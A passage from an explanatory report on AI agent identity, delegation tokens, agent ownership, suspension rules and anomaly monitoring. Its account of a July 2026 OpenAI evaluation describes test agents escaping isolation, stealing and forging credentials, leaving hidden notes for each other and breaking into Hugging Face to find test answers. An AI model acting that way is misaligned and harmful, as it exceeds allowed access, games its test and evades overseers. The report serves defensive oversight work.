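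A company can adopt token exchange and still have logs that don't identify the agent. The second token, which identifies the agent, is optional in the standard. If the program leaves it out, the provider can issue only an impersonation token, and the log will show only the manager. Even when the provider receives both tokens, it may leave the agent out of the token it issues. Jones and colleagues also warn providers to authenticate the program that requests an exchange, because otherwise anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others.

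Different kinds of token also represent the actor inconsistently, according to *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft that tries to fix this. The draft distinguishes the registered application, the party who authorised the access, and the actor now using it. Many deployments record only the application, so people have to guess the other two.

#### When the agent has a sub-agent

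If Harbor passes part of the task to a sub-agent called Room-finder, the provider can record the history by placing one actor inside another:

```json
"act": {
  "sub": "room-finder",
  "act": {
    "sub": "harbor"
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and Harbor is now an earlier actor. Under the standard, earlier actors are listed for information only. A service must base its access decision only on the token's main entries and the current actor.

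If Ferncliff suspends Harbor, the booking API can detect that Harbor started Room-finder's task, but the standard doesn't allow it to refuse the call for that reason. Ferncliff would also have to suspend Room-finder or have the identity provider refuse to issue it new tokens.

*SARC* takes the opposite approach. It defines the authority behind a call as whatever every party in the chain is allowed to do at that moment. If A₀ is the set of actions allowed to the manager, A₁ the set allowed to Harbor and A₂ the set allowed to Room-finder, then

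A = A₀ ∩ A₁ ∩ A₂

Fully suspending Harbor empties A₁ and therefore A, so Room-finder can do nothing on this task. It could still work on tasks from other agents. The framework's log entry would record the whole chain, the agent that planned the action, the agent that carried it out, the tool, the authority at that moment, and the result of each rule checked. The framework makes suspension more reliable, but every service that enforces a suspension needs current information about every party in the chain.

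Neither approach proves that the manager wanted the action. On the night of the 214 changes, a perfect token would have identified the twentieth customer as the person served and Harbor as the actor. Both entries would have been correct, even though the customer had no right to request changes at the other hotels and may not have meant to.

### Tying a credential to one program

Anyone who copies the sample token above can use it, unless the service also requires proof that the caller is the token's rightful holder. Workload identities can provide that proof, because a program with a SPIFFE certificate must use the matching private key to connect.

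*AI Identity* describes a further layer in which the program signs each request with its private key. The signature covers the request's type and address, the time, and a number that the program uses only once. Someone who finds the token in a log file cannot produce that signature. If the provider gives each running copy of Harbor its own key, a team can also tell the copies apart and suspend only the one that is misbehaving.

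Evidence of which identity an action ran under weakens when the request passes through several systems. A secure connection authenticates only the programs at its two ends, so a service behind a gateway identifies the gateway rather than the agent. A signed request can carry the agent's identity to the service if every system in between passes it on.

SPIFFE is also less useful between organisations. It can vouch for a program because the organisation controls the machines and can inspect what runs on them. South notes that another company can't make that inspection, and so has no independent basis for trusting the result. Every service at Ferncliff might accept Harbor's certificate, but a hotel might have little reason to accept it in its own booking system.

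The most important limit of these methods is that they don't check behaviour. *AI Identity* describes them as authenticating the container and not the content. If a malicious ticket takes control of Harbor, Harbor's program will sign the harmful requests with the right key. An intruder who has taken over the program can make it do the same.

### Signing each step of a delegation

With ordinary nested actors, a service has to trust the identity provider's account of the earlier steps. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose that each agent sign its own step. Their text is a working draft from June 2026, not a standard. In its strongest version, the process is roughly as follows:

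1. The identity provider creates an identifier for the task, which stays the same until the task ends.
2. An agent that wants to call the next service signs a statement containing the task identifier, the chain so far, the intended target, the time, and a digest of the previous state. A digest is a short value that software computes from data and that changes if the data changes.
3. The provider checks the signature and rejects the statement if it is too old, typically by more than about a minute.
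4. The provider combines the previous digest with a digest of the new statement, signs the result, and places it in the next token.

Leaving out some bookkeeping fields, the new digest is

dₙ = H(dₙ₋₁, H(sₙ))

where sₙ is the statement that the agent signed at step n and H is the function that computes digests. Because each digest depends on the one before it, nobody can remove or reorder a step without changing every later value. An agent joins the chain only when it acts towards another service, so receiving a token isn't enough. A recipient can sign a separate acknowledgement if the organisation wants proof that it accepted the task.

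The draft also offers versions that are easier to run, in which the provider asserts the chain and agents sign nothing. These would suit a company like Ferncliff, which has one identity provider and trusts it. Signed steps are more useful when several companies take part and may later disagree about what happened.

Prasad and colleagues say that a valid chain does not make the request safe. They add that investigators can check old steps only if somebody has kept the signed statements and the means of verifying them, including after keys change. If a task splits into branches, the draft doesn't guarantee a complete picture of all of them. Some versions hide part of the chain for privacy, in which case a service must not assume that the agents it can see are the only ones involved.

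Gaps in participation are also a problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, describes a related proposal with a formal result showing that one unverifiable agent undermines verification of every agent after it. A company that signs nine out of ten steps may therefore get much less than 90% of the benefit.

Complete chains may also be too long for the person at the start to check. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests predefined points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority. Stopping delays the work, but it shortens the part of the chain that investigators must reconstruct to find a human decision. *AI Identity* found in April 2026 that no production-ready standard yet let every service in a chain trace authority back to the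 person who gave it.

All of these methods identify agents through keys and records that an organisation controls. They reveal little about an operator who uses somebody else's credentials, as two companies found in July 2026.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well models find and exploit software flaws. Two models took part, though an unreleased research model did most of the damage. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and looked for answers to their test tasks. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August.

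Agents in the test environment obtained software from an internal package service. Many research workloads shared one credential for this service by design, so a log entry under that credential could not by itself identify an agent, even though OpenAI had intended its network controls partly to reduce the risk of poor attribution. The agents also used the credential to leave notes for one another in the package service, and some later notes contained other people's credentials.

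| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents obtain administrator credentials for the package service and create accounts of their own |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace the activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that stopping it is not required |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find an unauthorised account, take the service offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
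| 5–6 July | OpenAI rebuilds the service and removes the shared credential from new research workloads |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posts them on the message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems and collect more credentials there |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an AI agent system it cannot identify |
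| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to rotate credentials, and the two companies connect their investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly |

#### The June decision and the July revocation

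On 27 June, staff decided to let the evaluation run even though responders had already connected the suspicious activity to it, so poor attribution does not explain the decision. Separate identities might have given staff a more limited option, such as suspending the involved agents' access to the package service while the rest of the evaluation continued, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they would have taken it.

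Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission, about a month before the alert. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and has since set a rule for when staff should pause such activity.

The credentials that OpenAI revoked on 5 July were ones it had issued. When the evaluations resumed two days later, the agents found others. By 9 July they had an exposed credential belonging to a user of a third company, which OpenAI does not name, and they used that user's account to store files and further credentials. They obtained the 14 Hugging Face credentials a day later. OpenAI could not revoke any of these, because it had not issued them. It could only have stopped the agents or asked the other companies to act.

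The package service's own tokens also stopped being reliable evidence. On 9 July it issued anonymous access tokens valid for a year. On 13 July agents stole the service's token-signing key and used it to make an administrator credential that the service accepted. On 19 July agents running a different model found copies of the stolen key material and did the same. Someone who has the signing key can make new tokens whenever old ones are revoked, so the owner has to replace the key.

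#### An intruder without a name

At Hugging Face, the stolen credentials identified real users who had nothing to do with the attack. The intruder used many short-lived computing environments and left more than 17,000 recorded events. The company used AI tools to reconstruct the timeline and work out which credentials the intruder had touched. Even so, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack only to an autonomous agent system. The company did not know which model was behind it, or whether that model ran on a commercial service or on the attacker's own machines.

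Hugging Face still revoked and rotated the affected credentials, closed the flaws that the intruder had used, and advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. A company can cut off a credential without knowing who is using it, but it cannot then have the agents stopped at their source. OpenAI could have stopped them at once, but it did not yet know that the agents were its own, and the ExploitGym runs continued until 19 July.

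OpenAI learned that it was responsible through a routine request, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from the third company's account, and asked Hugging Face to rotate them. Hugging Face replied that it had already rotated two of them during its own response.

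Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same third-party account and the host name of OpenAI's package service. The host name alone would have been weak evidence, since an outsider could have routed an attack through OpenAI's server. The evidence became much stronger once both companies held the same stolen credentials. When OpenAI first got in touch on 17 July, it had not yet found those credentials and asked only whether it was a victim.

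## When nobody clearly owns the agent

Harbor has a named engineer Ferncliff's team can phone at 08:25. Suppose the alarm had concerned Ledger, the refund agent, and the register listed its owner as a finance manager who left in June. The team could identify the credential Ledger had used but would have nobody to ask whether 200 refunds in one night were a fault or the result of a cancelled conference.

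What makes somebody an owner is what they can do. An agent's owner must be able to:

- explain what the agent is for and what it should be doing at present
- approve the access it has, or have some of it removed
- answer an alarm about it while the answer still matters
- authorise its return to work after a suspension

The person listed in a register as an agent's owner may not be able to do these things. The finance manager can no longer do any of them. The engineer who built Ledger has since changed teams, and could explain it but may have no say over its access. An agent is orphaned when it has working credentials but no current owner.

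Several people can divide these tasks between them. In Entra Agent ID, Microsoft splits them between the sponsor and the technical administrator whom it calls the owner. Microsoft's *Agent owners sponsors managers* sets out the two roles, which with one later change look like this:

| Task | Sponsor | Microsoft's "owner" |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the purpose | Yes, this is the core of the role | Not required |
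| Approve access | Requests access and justifies it | Manages settings and credentials |
| Answer an alarm | Judges whether the behaviour is expected; can disable the agent | Can disable the agent |
| Restore the agent | No | Yes |

Sponsors can no longer re-enable an agent under documentation that Microsoft revised in September 2026, according to Entradiff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks such edits. Every agent identity must have a sponsor, but a technical owner is optional. Some agents will therefore have a sponsor who can stop them at night, but only a central administrator will be able to restart them. This is reasonable, since stopping an agent is more urgent than restarting it, but a company should decide beforehand which administrator to call.

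### Four different gaps

An agent may have no recorded owner, either because the owner field is blank or because the agent is missing from the register. In a January 2026 survey with 418 responses from IT and security professionals, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 82% of enterprises had agents they did not know about. Token Security, which sells tools for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. When an agent without a recorded owner turns up, the first job is to find out who created it. The creation log, the account whose credentials the agent uses, or the bill for its model calls may show this.

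An owner who has left is harder to spot than a missing one, because the owner field is still filled in. *Control 3.6*, part of a framework for US financial firms that run agents on Microsoft's software, points out that Microsoft's list of "ownerless" agents covers only those with no assigned owner. Ledger, whose departed manager is still on file, might therefore never appear there. The framework, which is guidance published on GitHub rather than a regulator's rule, uses "orphaned" more broadly, for agents whose owner, sponsor or maker has gone, whose working environment has been deleted, or which have been idle for a long time. In this report, an idle agent with an attentive owner does not count as orphaned, although idleness is a good reason to ask whether anybody still wants it.

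An agent can also have too many owners. At Ferncliff, finance might claim Ledger because it pays refunds, engineering because it wrote the program, and security because it issued the key. Companies have no settled convention for deciding which team owns an agent. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent from human actions*, 28% of respondents said that security led on agents' identity and access, 21% named development or engineering, 19% IT, and 9% the team that manages identities.

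Entra allows up to 100 sponsors for one agent identity, including up to five groups, and every member of a sponsoring group has a sponsor's rights. Microsoft limits the kinds of group that can be sponsors so that people can quickly and reliably find out who is responsible for an agent (*Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities*, 2026). But if the sponsor is a group of forty people, each may assume that someone else will respond to a problem at three in the morning. A workable rule is that any claimed owner may suspend the agent, but one named person, with a deputy, decides whether to restore it.

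Finally, the agent may belong to somebody outside the company. In July 2026, Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had broken in. Correcting the company's own register does not help in such cases, so outside agents need a different approach from orphaned ones.

### The argument for suspending an unowned agent

For a company's own agents, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Somebody must be able to say what a working agent should be doing.
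2. If nobody can, nobody can review the agent's access or explain its anomalies.
3. Access that nobody can review should not stay on.
4. Therefore an agent without an owner should lose its access.

An agent like Ledger needs somebody who knows its job. This need is easy to underrate because companies have kept older programs running for years after the people who wrote them left. But an engineer can read one of those programs to learn what it will do tonight, and cannot do that with Ledger. A good written description of Ledger's purpose would help a new owner learn the job faster, but it would not show whether a particular hotel had agreed to 200 refunds.

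A security team can review an agent's access when nobody clearly owns the agent, but the review will be worse. Ferncliff's team could see that Ledger had not used one of its permissions since March, and could ask whether it needed to export customer lists at all. But the team could not tell whether the unused permission was needed for a job that runs each December. It could also describe an unusual night in detail and still be unable to explain it. These gaps are a reason to cut the access back to what the reviewers can justify before cutting it off.

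#### A stale register

An agent may have a good owner even if the register is out of date. For example, everyone in finance may know that the new payments lead looks after the agent Ledger, and suspending it would then stop useful work over a clerical error. Any rule that suspends an agent as soon as its owner field goes blank is therefore a bad one.

A rule that gives a warning and a deadline can tolerate errors in the register. A real owner who hears that Ledger will lose access in two weeks can correct the record in minutes. If the warning reaches nobody in that time, an alarm probably wouldn't have reached anybody either. People responding to an alarm at night have only the register to go by, so an owner they can't find there is of little use to them, even if everyone in the finance department knows who it is.

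#### A critical service

Suppose Ledger is the only way hotel guests can get refunds. Suspending it would then cause certain and immediate harm, while leaving it without an owner would only risk harm. In this case, the premise that unreviewable access should not stay on is too strict if it requires immediate full suspension.

The usual reply is that an agent this important needs an owner more than any other. If Ledger's failure would stop refunds across the company, the head of the department that depends on it has a strong reason to take responsibility for it within days. Until then, the company can let Ledger keep issuing small refunds and send large ones to a person for approval. An exception for a critical agent should have an end date and name the person who granted it, because otherwise the agents that could do the most damage would go without an owner the longest.

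#### Anyone might claim it

The threat of suspension gives people a reason to claim ownership of agents they do not understand, to keep the work going. An intruder with an employee's account might also claim ownership of an agent to take over its access.

Access controls work reasonably well against intruders. Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* requires anyone assigning an owner or sponsor in the admin centre to hold the Agent ID Administrator role or already own the agent. *Control 3.6* requires a new owner to have a suitable licence and role and to be a member of the environment where the agent runs.

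None of these checks shows that the claimant knows anything about the agent. To test this, Ferncliff could ask the claimant to write down what Ledger is for, confirm or give up each of its permissions, and respond to a test alarm. Someone who cannot do this may still be useful as a custodian, who answers alarms and can restrict the agent but cannot give it more access.

Given these replies, the argument supports a milder conclusion. The lack of an owner justifies setting a deadline and gradually reducing the agent's access, then suspending it fully if nobody comes forward. Immediate suspension needs a further reason, such as signs of theft or an unregistered agent having access to sensitive systems. *Control 3.6* treats unregistered agents similarly. It calls for registering or removing those in personal use and immediately suspending those in a firm's production systems pending review.

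### "No owner, no credential"

*AI agent governance has an off switch problem* (Zorz, 2026) quotes a stricter rule from Zohar Along, chief executive of the vendor NewCore: "no owner, no credential". The rule is easiest to apply when somebody creates an agent, because nothing depends on the agent yet. Entra comes close to this by requiring a sponsor at creation. If a user requests a new agent identity through an application and names no sponsor, that user becomes the sponsor. The rule is much more disruptive for an agent already at work, because its credential would have to stop working on the day its owner resigned. A company can soften the rule by refusing to renew the credential after a grace period.

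Zorz also reports the best available figures on how ownership relates to cutting off an agent. In November 2026 the survey platform Gather asked 214 security leaders whether they could cut off a misbehaving agent, and two in three said they could not do it in a single step. Companies where each agent had a named owner were nearly three times as likely to have a single-step cut-off.

The article's description calls this a NewCore survey, and the only person quoted is NewCore's chief executive. Even if the survey were independent, it could not show that naming owners leads a company to build a way to cut agents off, because it measured both at the same time. A company might have built the cut-off first and recorded the owners while doing so, or a well-funded security team might be the cause of both.

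Along's explanation suggests a common cause. If each agent has its own identity at the identity provider, the company can record the owner and disable the agent in the same place. Most of the companies surveyed used three or more sign-in methods at once, and most let agents sign in with the credentials of the person they worked for. Listing owners in a spreadsheet would tell responders whom to call, which is useful in itself, but it would not let such a company cut off an agent in one step.

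Registers also miss some agents, and a rule that depends on the register cannot cover the ones it misses. Most of the leaders were confident that they could list every agent in their company, yet six in ten of those who were confident had found an agent in the past year that security had not approved or did not know about.

### From departure to suspension

When an owner leaves, the company usually knows weeks ahead. A working procedure makes use of that notice:

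1. Detect the departure from the leaving date in the personnel system, and list the person's agents.
2. Notify the owner's manager and any co-owners.
3. Pass each agent to a new owner, or to the manager or another custodian until there is one.
4. Set a grace period that ends on a stated date unless somebody accepts ownership.
5. Reduce the agent's access during that period, starting with the actions that are hardest to undo.
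6. Suspend the agent if the date passes, and keep its identity so that a later owner can restore it.

If Ledger's manager had followed the first three steps in June, Ledger would have had a new owner before the old one left, and the remaining steps would have been unnecessary. *Control 2.26*, a companion to *Control 3.6*, calls for sending the case to the firm's head of AI governance five business days before a sponsor's last day.

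#### Passing the agent on

When an agent's sponsor leaves the organisation, Entra automatically transfers sponsorship to that person's manager. Microsoft's *Agent ID governance overview* concludes that a human is always accountable for the agent. But according to Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios*, Entra doesn't announce the transfer unless the organisation has set up workflows to do so. The agent keeps its old permissions, and the manager may not know that it exists.

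Such a manager is recorded as the owner but meets no part of the definition at the time of transfer. Fixing this takes little work, since Microsoft's *Agent sponsor tasks* describes ready-made steps that email the manager and the co-sponsors. *Control 2.26* goes further and escalates the case if the new sponsor does not actively accept the role.

The handover can also fail because there is nobody to receive the agent. Microsoft has a separate rule that reassigns ownerless agents made with its Agent Builder tool to the previous owner's manager. Pentyala (2026) explains in *Agent 365 bulk reassign orphan agents using agent management rules* that this requires a manager on record for the previous owner. An administrator also has to select the waiting agents and run the rule, and Pentyala's own organisation had eight waiting. According to Microsoft, assigning a new owner to a shared agent by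 hand works only for agents built with two of its tools. A company that uses several platforms will therefore need a procedure for each.

#### How long to wait

The financial-sector framework sets different limits for agents in personal use, agents that serve a team, and enterprise agents, which include those that deal with customers.

| Situation | Personal | Team | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
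| No owner recorded: time to resolve (*Control 3.6*) | 30 days | 14 days | 7 days |
| Sponsor has left: time to resolve (*Control 3.6*) | 10 business days | 24 hours | Real time |
| Sponsor has left: what happens (*Control 2.26*) | No workflow required | Suspension within 10 business days if nobody takes over | Immediate suspension; new sponsor within 5 business days |

The time limits for a missing owner are shorter for agents that can do more harm. *Control 3.6* adds automatic suspension for enterprise agents whose cases remain unresolved. It also requires a director and compliance staff to approve action on enterprise agents, so a firm that adopts the seven-day limit should make sure those people can respond within it.

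The limits for a departed sponsor are less consistent. For a team's agent, one document allows 24 hours and the other ten business days, although *Control 3.6* says the shorter limit applies when two conflict. *Control 2.26* also contradicts itself on enterprise agents. Its table requires immediate suspension when the sponsor leaves, but its setup instructions tell administrators not to disable agents by default, because Microsoft's automatic transfer is supposed to keep them running. The instructions call for suspension only if the manager declines and nobody else takes over in time.

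The setup instructions are the better policy for a planned departure. Immediate suspension would disrupt agents that serve customers the most, on a date the firm had known about for weeks. But the instructions don't cover a manager who never replies, so silence should count as a refusal when the grace period ends. After a sudden dismissal, especially of someone who could have copied the agent's key, the firm has a reason to replace the key at once, whoever owns the agent.

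#### Reducing access first

Entra can already remove an agent's access gradually. An administrator can grant an agent an access package, which is a bundle of permissions with an end date. As that date approaches, the sponsor receives a notice and can ask for an extension. If the sponsor does nothing, the package lapses and the agent loses those permissions, except any it also holds by other routes. This is the right default for an orphaned agent, but it can take effect slowly. *Control 2.26* allows packages to last up to 365 days, so an agent whose owner left shortly after a renewal could keep its access for almost a year.

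Microsoft is also testing a policy for idle agents. Entradiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* describes a version that notifies owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent's identity after 90, and deletes it after 455. The year between disabling and deletion gives people time to notice that a once-a-year agent is disabled and restore it. The policy doesn't cover active agents without owners, which are more dangerous than idle ones. Ledger, for example, issues refunds every day, so it would never count as idle. Other preview policies would catch Ledger whether or not it was active, because they let administrators require a minimum number of sponsors and periodic confirmation from those sponsors that they still want the agent.

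For Ledger, a sensible sequence might be to cap refund size on the day the manager leaves, after a week remove access to customer records that routine refunds don't need, and suspend the agent after ten business days. Each step gives people another chance to notice and come forward, and those who ignored two emails may well call when a large refund fails.

### Outside agents and the Chinese binding scheme

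When an unfamiliar agent calls Ferncliff's booking system with a hotel's credential, Ferncliff can ask the hotel who is responsible for it. That fails if the hotel has never heard of the agent, or if the caller is not a customer. Ferncliff could refuse every agent whose operator does not give a name, but private people and small businesses may have good reasons not to identify themselves to every service their agents visit.

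China has built a national system meant to make operators traceable while keeping their names from the services they use. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's design but reports no results from use, because it predates the public launch planned for the third quarter of 2026. The researchers work for a company and state institutions involved in the system.

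The system divides the record between two state bodies. The Ministry of Public Security knows who the person is, and the State Information Center, a government data institution, knows which agents that person has. Binding an agent works as follows:

1. The person passes an identity check at the ministry's service, including a facial check. This happens once per person.
2. The ministry gives the State Information Center a reference number for that person, but no name.
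3. For each agent, the person registers a public key with the centre, which issues a credential linking that key to the person's anonymous digital identity.
4. When the agent calls a service that demands accountability, it presents a fresh proof that a verified person stands behind it. The service checks the proof and keeps a record.

Neither the centre nor the ministry can identify the person alone. A legal authority must compel the centre to hand over the reference number, then compel the ministry to match it to a name. The barrier is legal and organisational rather than mathematical. He and colleagues acknowledge that a state able to compel both bodies can identify anyone in the system, and that the person receives no notice when this happens. For organisations, a business registry takes the ministry's place.

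The scheme would give Ferncliff some assurance that a court could eventually find somebody to hold responsible. But at 08:25 the company would still have no owner who could tell the team what the agent was for or whether its behaviour was expected. The team would have to decide on its own evidence whether to refuse the agent's calls.

Refusing one agent might not achieve much either. The person could link a second agent and return, and Ferncliff could not tell that the same person was behind both. He and colleagues concede that their design therefore weakens services' ability to ban people. They partly address this with a central power to cut off all of one person's agents through the shared reference number, without learning the person's name. Because services check a new proof on each call, the agents would fail at the next call that requires one. The cutoff would have no effect at services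 that do not ask for proof, and binding an agent is voluntary under current law.

He and colleagues call this power a "pseudonymous kill switch". The State Information Center is technically able to use it alone, but its procedures require a formal request from an authorised government agency. The paper leaves open which agencies qualify, what appeal a blocked person has, and whether anyone will publish figures on the power's use. It also leaves open whether a blocked person loses existing credentials or only the ability to link new agents.

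Those gaps make it hard to describe this power as quarantine, which has to be reversible. Without an appeal, there may be no way to undo it. The power is also very broad. A person whose booking agent misreads a ticket could lose an unrelated agent that pays the household's bills, even though the evidence concerned only the booking agent.

The cut-off may also apply to the wrong person. He and colleagues expect a black market in verified identities, like those that other real-name systems have produced. One person who has passed the facial check can link any number of agents for somebody else. Cutting off that person would stop all those agents at once, which is useful in an emergency, but the real operator could then pay someone else to pass the check and start again.

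## What counts as anomalous behaviour

A team that knows who owns an agent knows who to ask about an alarm, but not what the alarm means. The agent may have done something rare, forbidden or harmful, and an action can be any one of these without being the other two.

| Behaviour | Rare? | Forbidden? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A storm closes an airport, and Harbor extends 34 holds overnight because 34 hotels ask it to | Yes | No | No |
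| Concierge reads the staff rota every morning to tell guests who is at the front desk, although company policy bars it from staff records | No | Yes | No |
| Ledger pays refunds on forged cancellation notices, in ordinary amounts and within its limit | No | No | Yes |

Comparing an agent's behaviour with its own past can reveal only rare behaviour. A rule can catch forbidden behaviour if someone has written the rule and the log records the information needed to apply it. Identifying harmful behaviour takes knowledge from outside the log, such as whether a guest really cancelled. Harbor's 214 changes were both rare and harmful, but the credential permitted all of them, so a monitor that flagged only refused calls would have missed them.

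### Building a baseline

A baseline is the record of an agent's normal activity against which a monitor measures deviations. For Harbor, it might cover these features:

| Feature | Normal for Harbor | A change worth noticing |
|---|---|---|
| Tools called | Ticket lookup, booking change, reply | First use of the export function |
| Data volume | A few reservations per ticket | Every guest record on the platform |
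| Destinations and sources | Internal services, one server address | Calls from an unknown address |
| Hours | Mostly daytime, a little at night | Hundreds of changes before dawn |
| Failed requests | A handful a day | A run of refusals from different services |
| Requests for new permissions | None | Any |

The useful measurements depend on the agent's job. According to AWS's customer guidance page *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, generic thresholds cause false alarms or missed detections. AWS suggests tracking outgoing email and retrievals across customers for a support agent, commits and commands for a coding agent, and queries and joins between tables for a data-analysis agent. Counting customers per ticket would have caught Harbor within about a minute.

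The baseline period has to be long enough to include the agent's regular cycles. A one-week baseline makes normal month-end activity look anomalous, and a one-month baseline misses seasonal work, such as jobs that run only in December. But a year of records would include the behaviour of several earlier versions of the agent. For an agent like Harbor, a few weeks of history, with known seasonal jobs noted separately, is a reasonable compromise. The company may have to assemble that history itself, because current agent frameworks do not maintain baselines across sessions, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026).

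AWS recommends baselines that adjust as the agent's activity varies, which reduces false alarms. But they also adjust to an intruder who increases the activity slowly enough. An intruder's calls can also enter the baseline when it is first recorded. Somebody had created a second credential under Harbor's name eleven days before the altered bookings, and if that person had used it every night, a baseline recorded over those days would have included those calls.

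### From a deviation to a score

Suppose that on the ten previous nights Harbor made the following numbers of booking changes between 02:00 and 04:00:

5, 9, 6, 3, 7, 7, 3, 6, 9, 5

The mean, μ, is 6. The standard deviation, σ, which measures how far the nights typically stray from the mean, is 2. A common score, the z-score, expresses a new count x as a number of standard deviations from the mean:

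z = (x − μ) / σ

| Situation | Changes, x | Score, z |
|---|---|---|
| A busy but ordinary night | 9 | 1.5 |
| Harbor at 02:45, five minutes into the incident | 14 | 4 |
| The night after the storm | 40 | 17 |
| Harbor at 03:55 | 214 | 104 |

The counts probably don't follow a bell curve, because hotels' requests come in bursts, and ten nights show little about how large those bursts can be. A score of 4 or more may therefore turn up more often than the once in about 30,000 nights that a bell curve would predict. The harmless night after the storm scored far higher than Harbor did at 02:45, when a quick response would have prevented about 200 of the changes.

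The formula fails for some of the most informative features. If every earlier ticket had affected exactly one customer, the standard deviation would be zero and the score undefined. A monitor can also treat any value it has never recorded before as a signal. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) uses z-scores for volumes and novelty checks for events such as a new outside destination or a program's first read of a dataset. Detecting the 01:10 export would have required a novelty check. The export happened outside the two-hour window and changed no bookings, so it would not have affected the score above.

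Features can also be unremarkable separately but odd together. Forty changes on forty tickets is a busy night, while forty changes on one ticket needs explaining. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

x is a list of feature measurements, μ is the list of their averages, and Σ is a table of how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. With a single feature, D is the absolute value of the z-score.

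Isolation forests and sequence models detect anomalies without using averages. An isolation forest repeatedly splits past activity at random and gives a high score to any hour that takes only a few splits to separate from the rest. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* applies one to hourly records of actions, refusals, destinations and bytes. It also uses sequence models, which raise an alert when the next event is not among those most likely to follow the previous events.

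### Signals that need no baseline

All of these scores measure how statistically unusual an event is, but somebody still has to work out why it happened. Other events are strong evidence by themselves, even the first time they occur.

| Signal | What it establishes | Innocent explanation | Enough to act on alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's key found in public | Outsiders can use the key | None that makes the key safe again | Yes, against the key |
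| Use of a decoy credential | Somebody tried a credential with no legitimate use | A security scan | Yes, once the team has ruled out a scan |
| Attempt to create an administrator account | The caller wants more power | The agent's job includes managing accounts | Yes for Harbor, no for an account-management agent |
| New credential added under the agent's name | Another way to act as the agent now exists | Routine key replacement | Only if nobody authorised it |
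| Spike in activity | The count is unusual | Many | No, but it justifies an immediate look |

An agent's key can be exposed while the agent is working perfectly, so exposure alone isn't evidence of anomalous behaviour. If somebody finds Harbor's key on a public website, the team should still restrict it, as AWS does automatically with exposed keys.

A decoy credential is a key that looks valid, which a security team leaves where an intruder might search, such as in an old configuration file. No program needs it, so any use is suspect. An agent that uses one may have been hijacked, or it may have tried the decoy simply because its own key had failed. Restricting the agent is justified in either case, but the team would look for an outsider only if it suspected a hijacking.

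Creating an administrator account or adding a new credential is a definite signal only because Harbor's job is so narrow. Datadog's *Entra Agent ID* (2026) advises security teams to watch for new credentials on agent blueprints, Microsoft's templates for agents, because anyone who adds a credential to a blueprint can take over every agent built from it. Routine key replacement creates the same kind of log entry, so the team needs to check who made the change. At Ferncliff, the change came from the account of a contractor who had already left, which should have been enough to block the new credential that day.

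Microsoft makes a similar distinction when it rates the risk of sign-ins. It may rate an unfamiliar sign-in as low, medium or high risk, depending on how unfamiliar the sign-in is. Microsoft always rates a leaked credential as high risk, because it has found proof of the leak.

### Microsoft's detections for risky agents

Entra ID Protection, Microsoft's service for spotting compromised accounts, also builds a baseline for each agent and flags departures from it. Microsoft lists six detections. The last column of this table covers what each would have done on the night of the altered bookings if Harbor had signed in through Entra.

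| Detection | Trigger | Harbor's night |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | The agent targets resources it does not usually access | Probably no alert, since the changes and the export both used the booking API |
| Sign-in spike | The agent signs in more often than usual | Probably no alert, since one token can cover hundreds of calls |
| Failed access attempt | The agent tries and fails to reach something it is not authorised to use | No alert, since the credential permitted every call |
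| Sign-in by risky user | The agent signs in on behalf of a user whom Microsoft already considers risky | No alert, since Harbor used its own credential |
| Confirmed compromised | An administrator marks the agent as compromised | An entry only after the team had reached that conclusion |
| Threat intelligence | Activity matches attack patterns known to Microsoft | Possible, if Microsoft recognised the address behind the export |

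Unfamiliar resource access and the sign-in spike are statistical signals, and a new assignment could cause an agent to trigger both. Microsoft treats a failed access attempt as a possible sign that someone is replaying a stolen token. An agent would trigger the same alert if it had lost a permission in a reorganisation or was trying every route to its goal.

Sign-in by a risky user concerns the person, not the agent, but it is still useful because a thief with a hotel manager's account could give harmful instructions to an agent that is working perfectly. "Confirmed compromised" records a human decision. Choosing it raises the agent's risk to high, which triggers any company policy that blocks high-risk agents. Threat intelligence can be the strongest of the six, but it depends on somebody having seen the attack before.

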